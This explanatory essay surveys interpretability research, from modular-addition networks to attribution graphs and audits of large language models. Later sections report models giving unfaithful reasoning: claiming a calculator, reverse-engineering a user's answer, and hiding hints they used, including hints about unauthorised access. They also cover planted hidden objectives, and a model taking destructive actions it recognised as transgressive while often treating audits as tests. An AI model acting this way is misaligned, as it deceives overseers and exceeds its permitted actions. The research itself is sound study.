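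A shorter proof uses the network's structure. Gross and colleagues showed that they only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers. If the network is right about all the simpler sequences that can stand in for a sequence with four different numbers, it must be right about that sequence too. The order of the numbers has almost no effect, so the proof can assume the worst order instead of trying each one.

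The shortest proofs use the full explanation. A number well below the largest gets so little attention that its exact value hardly matters, so these proofs can treat all such numbers as a group and assume the most harmful one each time.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
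| Use the full explanation (best version) | 2 million | 70.2% |

These figures are averages over 151 networks trained from different random starting points. The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs tended to rely on more understanding of the network. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was also higher for networks that the explanation fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

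This gives a numerical answer to how much detail is enough. The shortest proof is enough for a person who will settle for a guarantee of 70 per cent, but not for one who needs 95 per cent. But a weak guarantee doesn't always mean the explanation is poor. The networks' weights include small irregularities with no apparent pattern. In practice these largely cancel out, but unless the researchers can say why, the proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way. In one attempt to shorten the proof further, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, the guarantees will get weaker as networks gain layers, however well people understand the networks.

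Someone also has to find the explanation before it can shorten a proof. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about these networks, and that they could not find a way to check the copying step with little computation.

### Networks that add differently

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can learn different methods for modular addition. They trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Standard transformers used the method described above, which they call the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally, the network learned another method, which they call the Pizza.

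A Pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the circle of five, the point halfway between 3 (at 216°) and 4 (at 288°) is at 252°. Doubling that gives 504°, so the answer is again 2. The halfway point is inside the circle, 0.81 of the way from the centre to the edge, and this shrinks all the scores:

score of c = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

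The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 0 and 2 it is only 0.31, so the right answer has a much smaller lead. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the centre, although their sums are different. Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

The two methods should produce different results, so Zhong and colleagues could test which one a network was using. Averaging treats the inputs alike, so in a Pizza network a small change to either input's representation should have the same effect on a score. The effects were 99 per cent similar in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent in the standard one. After the researchers isolated a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation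 in its scores and the Clock formula for 75 per cent.

Varying the size of the networks and the strength of attention produced sharp changes from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others did not use circles at all. An explanation that is correct for one network may therefore be wrong for another with the same task, almost the same design and equally good answers. A company that retrained its model would have to check whether the old explanation still applied.

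*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) plays down the difference between Clock and Pizza networks, arguing that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem gives the conditions for recovering a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

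This reply is reasonable for describing what such networks have in common. But predicting which sums a network is most likely to get wrong requires the more detailed account, because only the Pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle.

### What the neurons do

Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the block of neurons, but not how the neurons compute one from the other. This is a large gap, because the Clock method needs the network to multiply sines and cosines, while each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

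Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for Pizza networks, in which the neurons have to double an angle. They found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. With infinitely many rectangles, the total area would be exactly two-thirds of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is the score the network needs. A real network has only 512 neurons, divided among a few frequencies, so its total is only approximate, though close.

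Yip and colleagues used this explanation to prove a limit on the approximation's error in estimating the area. For the four frequencies of their main network, the proven limit is 48 to 70 per cent. They measured the actual error by trying every input and found it was 3 to 5 per cent. A limit of 100 per cent or more would be uninformative, so the proof confirms that the explanation captures something real about the network, but most of the network's precision is still unexplained. They also trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency for its input and its output, as the explanation requires.

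*The Clock and the Pizza* also shows that a formula can predict a network's scores well without describing how the network computes them. Across all its scores, the paper's main network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (98 per cent of the variation against 86). Yet it was running a Pizza, along with a weaker set of waves at twice the frequency that helped with the difficult pairs, and the two together produced scores that looked like a Clock's. Rudin made the same point about ProPublica's formula for COMPAS scores.

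Yip's explanation may not apply to Nanda's original network, which used the Clock algorithm. Still, people had been describing such networks as fully reverse-engineered while treating most of what their neurons did as a black box.

### Many explanations of the same network

Zhong's two methods occurred in different networks, and tests could distinguish them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether a single network could have several explanations that all pass the standard tests.

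They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One of several ways to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both methods give the same results through different intermediate steps.

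The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search it exhaustively. They found 85 *circuits*, meaning parts of the network that still give the right output when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then found an average of about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as simple logical steps. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another, for a network with four possible inputs.

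They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate methods and searching the network for places that responded to interventions as each method predicted. They found perfect matches for both methods, 159 in total.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

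How much this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. For those who want a single explanation, choosing the simplest did not work because too many tied. Méloux and colleagues think stricter tests might help, such as requiring researchers to account for all of a network's activity and justify whatever their explanation leaves out.

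The addition network probably has fewer competing explanations than these networks. An explanation of it has to fit 113 scores for each of 12,769 input pairs, while an explanation of "exclusive or" has to fit only four cases. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, although the decline stopped after four functions. But nobody has exhaustively searched the addition network for other explanations, so the claim that it has only one good explanation is untested.

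Differences between explanations don't matter to an auditor unless they affect what she needs to know. If a parole model had 1,000 working explanations and none of them used ethnicity, she could report that without choosing among them. If half of them used it, she would be wrong to report just the first one she found.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. In the results, areas of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance, and wanted to show that others were making the same mistake.

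*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks have a similar fault. It collects studies in which these methods produced convincing results for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In its own demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Presumably even random weights pass on some information about which words a sentence contains. The classifier found information that was present in the network but that the network wasn't using to judge anything.

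The paper mainly argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical and causal claims inferred from limited data. They should report how uncertain an explanation is, check that it survives changes to the analysis, and ask whether other explanations fit the evidence equally well. One safeguard, which the paper calls a low bar, is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and see whether the real one gives a clearly stronger result. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the conventional 5 per cent level, because the real network would beat all of them by chance only 1 time in 21. For some questions, partly trained versions make a better comparison.

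Nanda's account meets this standard. A network with random weights can't add, so the removal tests would have no correct answers to destroy. The versions saved during training are an even better comparison. At the end of the memorising period, the network answered the training pairs correctly, but the same tests showed that it was not relying on the five frequencies. The method can therefore give a negative result, an ability the salmon study found lacking.

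The paper acknowledges that randomised copies do not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. It attributes that problem to *overdetermination*, where a network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. Removing one may not change the behaviour, because another can still produce it. The paper advises researchers to report all the explanations that fit, and to try more varied interventions to narrow them down.

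The paper also answers likely objections. Even if a network has one true algorithm, researchers still need evidence that singles it out. Those who care only about an explanation's usefulness should also compare it with a random network, since a useless method can do well on a badly designed test. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate ideas. That seems right, since Nanda and colleagues noticed waves first and tested them afterwards.

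### Explanations that change with a synonym

Researchers can't study every weight in a large language model as they did in these small networks. A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a simpler stand-in network to imitate part of the model. Each unit of the stand-in, called a *feature*, ideally responds to one thing people can name.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff tested how stable these features are. In their example, an auditor screens requests by looking at the most active features. One request activates features about culturing a pathogen, so she blocks it. After a slight rewording, the most active features are about workplace culture, so she lets it through.

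Researchers reworded sentences for five small open models and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For one stand-in for GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the original features in the top 20 at the worst-affected layer. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 remained. Other stand-ins were steadier, and one kept about 16 after a single synonym replacement.

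Some of this instability may come from the models themselves. When one word was replaced with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction 21 per cent of the time, and if a model processes a reworded sentence differently, a faithful stand-in should show different features. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between the stand-in and the model directly. For a given layer, they calculated an upper limit on the gap across a whole region of inputs, including untested ones. On GPT-2 the gap grew in later layers, and they think the features there arguably no longer support a meaningful interpretation.

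The paper shows the limits of current stand-ins and current proofs, much as the accumulating errors in Gross's work do. Despite its title, it doesn't prove that mechanistic explanation is impossible. When Ladner and Althoff retrained one of the stand-ins to stay close to the model on reworded sentences too, the guaranteed limit fell by about 90 per cent. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every rewording they considered. Their method also checks one layer at a time, because it can't yet follow a set of inputs through an entire model.

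Méloux and colleagues mention theoretical work suggesting that some questions about a network's inner workings are inherently hard to compute, so even a perfectly accessible network might take too long to analyse. The addition network is small enough to avoid this problem, but Nanda and colleagues still needed a great deal of manual work to analyse it.

### Arithmetic as the standard

Anyone can verify whether the addition network's answers are right, even if people disagree about what its neurons are doing. A computer can work out all 12,769 possible sums and compare them with the network's output in less than a second. This check requires no explanation of how the network works, and it leaves no input untested.

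The explanation does give her a reason why the answers are right. The cosine is largest when c equals the remainder of a + b, so any network that scores candidates this way will give the right answer, provided its errors are small. This trigonometry both describes how the network produced the answer and justifies accepting it. The memorising network's method gave no such justification, because it gave correct answers to the training pairs only by repeating the training data, and it would have repeated a misprint in the same way.

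People still have to decide whether they want remainders. A shop that used this network to add up a bill would charge £7 for two items at £60 each, and nothing in the weights would look wrong. But once someone has chosen the task, arithmetic determines the correct answer in every case, and the shopkeeper and the customer will agree on it. Tom's hospital could understand its kidney-allocation network as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues understand theirs and still have no table of correct places in the queue to check it against.

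## A language model's account of how it adds

Large language models can add too, and they will describe their method if asked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared one such description with what they found inside the model. They gave the sum 36 + 59 to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024.

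Claude answered 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers found two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit, but no carrying. Nobody at Anthropic had programmed either calculation. According to the company's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, models learn their own strategies in training, and the developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

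### Building an attribution graph

To find these calculations, the researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which parts of a model drive which others as it answers one prompt. The companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method, which goes roughly like this:

1. Train a more readable replacement for the model's blocks of neurons, made of features like those that Ladner and Althoff tested. Training penalises the replacement for failing to reproduce what the neurons do and for using many features at once. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word or word fragment.
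2. Correct the replacement for a single prompt. It had an error of about 22 per cent by the researchers' measure, so they add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention, meaning its choice of which earlier words to take information from.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the features it affects. The number on the arrow is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. If a feature has an activity of 2 and the connection a strength of 0.5, it contributes 1.
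4. Simplify the graph. A program removes the features with little influence on the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.
5. Go back to the original model, turn some of the features up or down, and see whether the effects match the graph.

The last step is needed because the error nodes guarantee that the corrected replacement gives the same output as the original on that prompt. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

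### Two paths to 95

On the rough path, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a *lookup-table feature*, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates features for sums ending in 5. Ameisen's team also found a path of intermediate precision, so describing only two paths is a simplification.

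The two results together determine the answer. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. Consecutive numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so this method works whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to the wrong answer, 85.

The model needs the lookup features as an intermediate step because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly. A feature adds up a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature for sums equal to 5 were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions in different pairs, so at least one of them must also pass the threshold, although neither sum is 5.

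Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 would. But when they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, Claude answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2, so they warn against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

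The lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also activates on text that contains no written sum. One such text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Claude correctly predicts the year, 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers swapped in the lookup feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, working at about the same time as the Anthropic team, found evidence that language models add with a version of the Clock method used by the small network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features are mostly rougher and finer versions of the same thing, although some, such as those for sums that start with particular digits, don't fit.

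### A right answer with the wrong account

The answer is right, and the method Claude described would justify it, because 6 + 9 is 15, the tens make 80, and 80 + 15 is 95. But Claude apparently didn't use that method to produce the answer.

In column addition, the tens digit depends on whether there is a 1 to carry. If Claude had been carrying, shutting down the last-digit path should have affected the tens digit, but both altered answers still began with 9. This is good evidence that Claude wasn't carrying, but it isn't conclusive, because 9 + 9 also leaves a 1 to carry. A sharper test would swap in the lookup feature for numbers ending in 2 and 2. Carrying would then give 84, while the two paths would give 94, the number ending in 4 that is closest to 92.

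The difference matters when deciding how far to trust the model. A person who carries correctly can add numbers of any length by repeating the same steps, so somebody who believed Claude's description would expect it to handle ten-digit sums. A memorised table for last digits and a rough estimate give no such assurance. The researchers could see how each feature behaves on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found similar connections across that range, but their evidence doesn't cover longer sums.

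Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right. Nothing required its explanation to match its method. People can also give a plausible reason that is not the real one, as the shoppers with the identical stockings did.

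A model's account of itself can also be roughly correct. In another case, Claude read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side of her abdomen, and had to name one further symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, then explained that her symptoms pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before the word appeared. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. So the stated diagnosis had contributed to the answer. But the graph also showed that pregnancy had counted for far more than most of her symptoms, which the explanation didn't mention.

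### What the graphs leave out

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They chose the published cases from the successes and say that even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

One reason is that the graphs take the model's attention as given. Claude was asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it chose B. According to the graph, it chose B because of a feature for the text that follows "(B)". The graph doesn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the right year, because that happened through attention. A doctor who wanted to know why a model had chosen one of three treatments could get an equally uninformative answer.

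Error nodes cause other failures. When the researchers entered a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but they could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error node.

The labels can be wrong too. The researchers first labeled a lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, when they had only examples of text to go on. They could catch the mistake because addition let them plot the feature's activity for every pair of numbers. They point out that dozens of features related to refusing requests must be much harder to tell apart, since no such plot is possible for them.

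Interventions support this account of the sum, but both the account and the interventions depend on a replacement model that only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that when they made the same change to both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more in later layers. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the small network, in which the researchers could replace most of the neurons with formulas and lose almost nothing.

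### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude described its addition after giving the answer, so the description can't have influenced the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. The model then uses this text as input when it writes the answer, so the text can influence the answer and might seem a better record of how the model reached it.

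Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains of thought. In the first, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, much as its written reasoning described.

In the other two, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed only a guess. The researchers allow that it may have been doing something their method could not detect. In the other, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude's text read like a calculation leading to 4, but it had worked backwards from the user's answer. Its next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. The true value is about 0.76.

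Changing the suggested answer confirmed this. Claude's reasoning about the cosine consistently arrived at the number the user had proposed, while its reasoning about the square root arrived at the correct result every time. Anyone can run this test without looking inside the model, but it requires a good guess about what might be influencing the answer.

### Planted hints

Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same idea on a larger scale. According to Anthropic's post about the work, they gave multiple-choice questions to two models that write out their reasoning, with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints cited a Stanford professor, and others were in data attached to the question. After confirming that a model had used the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues had devised this kind of test in 2023, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models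 More Faithful?* (2025) had already found that models trained to reason in writing mention such cues significantly more often than other models do.

More often was still not very often:

| Model | Mentioned the hint (all types) | Mentioned the hint (improperly obtained information) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

The second column includes prompts that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to a system containing the answer. The chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

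Suppose hints determine 20 answers out of 100. A model that mentions them 25 per cent of the time will mention five and leave out 15, so 95 chains of thought will mention no hint, and a hint will have determined the answer in 15 of those. Someone who reads one of the 95 learns almost nothing from the omission, because the chance that a hint determined the answer falls only from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent.

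Chen's team also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. They often made up a justification instead. In one example, the question was which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

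*Lie to Me* (2026), a newer test, found higher rates. Averaged over five types of hint, they range from 39.8 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. At the upper rate, a chain of thought that mentions no hint would usefully reduce the reader's suspicion from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

But DeepSeek R1 scored 66.6 per cent here and 39 per cent in the earlier test, so the rate seems to depend heavily on which hints researchers use and how they judge the replies. It also varies within a single model. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned 96.4 per cent of the hints about grading but only 24.2 per cent of those that encouraged it to agree with someone's opinion, so a good score on one type of hint is poor evidence of a good score on another.

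### Why a chain of thought is not an explanation

These results support a more general argument. Developers train models to generate chains of thought that resemble human reasoning or lead to correct answers, and the text can do either without describing what is happening inside the network. Even a useful chain of thought leaves out how the network produces each step. A line that reads "36 + 59 = 95", for example, doesn't show the two paths that the network used to get the sum.

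The main reply is that a chain of thought can still be informative if the model can't do the task without it. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in one go has to write down the intermediate results and use them, so the text will contain much of the real calculation. A reader can test this by changing an intermediate result and seeing whether the final answer changes to match. Anthropic acknowledges that its quiz questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model might have to reveal how it reached its answer.

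Chen's team trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems to make it rely more on its written reasoning. It mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. This is discouraging, but it doesn't refute the reply, because the researchers again measured the rate on multiple-choice questions and did not show what happens when the model needs its written reasoning.

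A model's written reasoning seems reliable about the steps a task requires, but it can omit other influences on the answer. A model that assesses loans might have to write out an applicant's income, debts and repayments to calculate what she can afford, and an auditor could rely on those figures. If the model also scored her lower because of her postcode, it would not need to write that down.

The difficulty remains in newer models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less reliable for monitoring than the previous model's, and auditors need methods beyond reading it.

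### What a model can report about itself

Some of what models write about themselves does depend on their internal state. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, it said it could not find a sports figure of that name. They found that Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. This happens with Michael Jordan, so Claude answers "basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named a sport at random.

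So Claude's reply that it did not know reflected an internal signal. But that signal seems to track whether a name is familiar, which is only a proxy for whether Claude knows the answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

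A more ambitious study came out in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for everything inside a model that it is in a position to put into words. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the model's activity at one layer would affect the words it produces, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, so that it would reflect what the activity generally disposes the model to write. Apart from some rescaling, the calculation is

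word scores = W × J × activity

where J is the averaged effect of that layer on the last one, and W is the model's own final step for turning activity into word scores. The highest scores give a short list of words for each moment.

For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens detected words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" inside the model. The lens also detected "halfway" and "done", which tracked the model's progress and appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

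The researchers call this reportable part of the activity the *J-space*. It holds only a small part of what the model represents. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division between reportable and unreportable activity to one in the brain. People can describe a plan to go shopping but not the processing that adjusts their posture. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

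In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the study from the perspective of the neuroscientific theory that inspired it. They discussed the study with Jack Lindsey while Anthropic was still revising the report, and some of the revisions responded to their questions, so their commentary is closer to peer review than to an independent replication.

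Claude may have described carrying because the lookup feature for 6 and 9 lies outside the J-space, the part it can report on. It would then have had only textbook descriptions of addition to draw on. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by applying the lens while a model adds.

Even a perfect list of reportable words would not fully explain the model's reasons. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. A list also leaves out how the model used each concept. If "debt" appeared while a model was assessing a loan, an auditor would still have to find out whether the debt counted for or against the applicant. And a model that could report something may not do so, as happened with the planted hints.

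In one experiment, Gurnee's team trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and prompted it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although the team had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space after training, and removing them undid most of the improvement. Peters had argued that people live up to the reasons they give, and that explanation tools such as LIME do not affect a network's behaviour in this way. Practice at giving reasons did affect this model's later behaviour, but only because the researchers used that practice to change its weights.

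## Auditing a large language model before release

Before releasing a language model, a developer has to judge whether it will behave acceptably. There is no list of correct behaviour to check it against, and people disagree about what such a list would contain. When an auditor finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound, or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers can learn how often auditors miss faults only by giving them models with known faults. In 2025, Marks and colleagues created such a model by training it to pursue a hidden objective.

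### Finding a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this model to test automated auditors, which are AI agents that plan and carry out an investigation by themselves. The agents had to find the root cause of the model's misbehaviour. Those with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in English did better than the baseline agents. They could also succeed without access to the training data that had caused the misbehaviour, which was an advance on earlier work.

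This matters because outside auditors may not get the training data. But the tool requires access to the model's internal activity, which they may not get either. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It had ten business days of access through an API, which lets users send prompts to a model and receive its replies. Ordinary API access lets auditors see what a model does with a task, but not its internal activity.

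Finding a planted objective is also weaker evidence than it seems that an audit would find an accidental one. Marks's team chose the fault and gave it a definite cause, so there was something specific to find. An accidental objective might come from many parts of the training data, and might look like an exaggerated version of something the developer wanted. But it could be easier to find if researchers had trained the planted one to stay hidden and the accidental one had no such training.

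Suppose 5 in 100 new models have a hidden objective, and an audit clears 80 per cent of the models that don't. If the audit catches 90 per cent of hidden objectives, a model that passes has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of having one. If it catches 30 per cent, the chance is 4.4 per cent, only slightly below the original 5 per cent. Tests with deliberately planted objectives can show that auditors catch 90 per cent of those, but the developer needs the rate for objectives that arise by accident, which nobody knows.

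### Putting internal activity into words

The tool is called a *natural language autoencoder*. It works on the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at one point in a text, in a single layer somewhere past the middle of the network. Fraser-Taliente's team made two copies of the model and trained them together:

1. The *verbaliser* receives the numbers and writes a description.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers.
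3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

The team measured success by how much of the variation in the activity survived this round trip:

score = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance of the activity from its mean)

If the average squared distance from the mean is 10 and the average squared error is 3, the score is 0.7. A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they lost at least a fifth of the variation.

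A high score doesn't show that a description is true. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows what the activity encodes. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "rabbit" meant something unrelated to rabbits. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. The descriptions stayed readable and became more informative as training went on.

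The descriptions still contain false statements. A description of a text that mentions a historical dynasty, for example, may name a king who isn't in the text. The researchers found that the descriptions are usually right about the theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points in the text, so they read the descriptions for repeated themes. This is sensible for generating ideas, but an auditor often needs the specifics. If the word "deception" recurs, she has to know whether the model is planning to deceive its user or only summarising a spy novel.

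To test whether the descriptions capture anything that affects the output, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot. The description at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. When they added enough of it, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. So the tool had captured something that influenced the rhyme, but only partly.

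### Why Claude answered in Russian

Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the tool's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, not English. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

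This led the team to a fault in the training data. Someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in their original languages, so the model had learned to guess a user's native language and answer in it. The team looked at five such transcripts, each involving a different language, and found that references to the language appeared well before the model started writing in it.

The case meets most of the four requirements for checking a system's reasons. The descriptions offered an explanation of what produced the reply, and the malformed data independently supported it. The standard was easy to choose, since people who write in English generally want an answer in English. Coverage is the weak point, because five transcripts can't show that every unwanted change of language has this cause.

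Most questions about a model's *alignment*, or how far it acts as people intend, are harder to settle. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic said that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. From evidence inside the model, Anthropic inferred that Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

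Evidence of this kind typically includes features like those in the addition study. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, describes features with labels such as "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". If the guilt feature is active while a model deletes someone's files, the model probably represents the deletion as something people would condemn. This is useful to know because better instructions may help a model that doesn't recognise that an action is forbidden, but are less likely to help one that does.

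But the model's awareness doesn't explain why it deleted the files. That awareness was a reason not to delete them, so the developer still has to find what motivated the model, perhaps a strong tendency to finish the task. The feature labels may also be misleading, because researchers can't check a guilt feature against every possible case the way they could check the addition features.

### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

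Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". How much of the model did Anthropic have to check to reach that conclusion?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit that mostly examined the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. For this release, the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. It also examined activity inside the model. In 36 per cent of the transcripts, this evidence suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced at least one of its decisions.

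Anthropic judged the results by two standards. The first was how the model compared with others, and Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on the behavioural audit. The second was whether the company itself judged the remaining risk to be low. A model could meet the first standard and still be dangerous.

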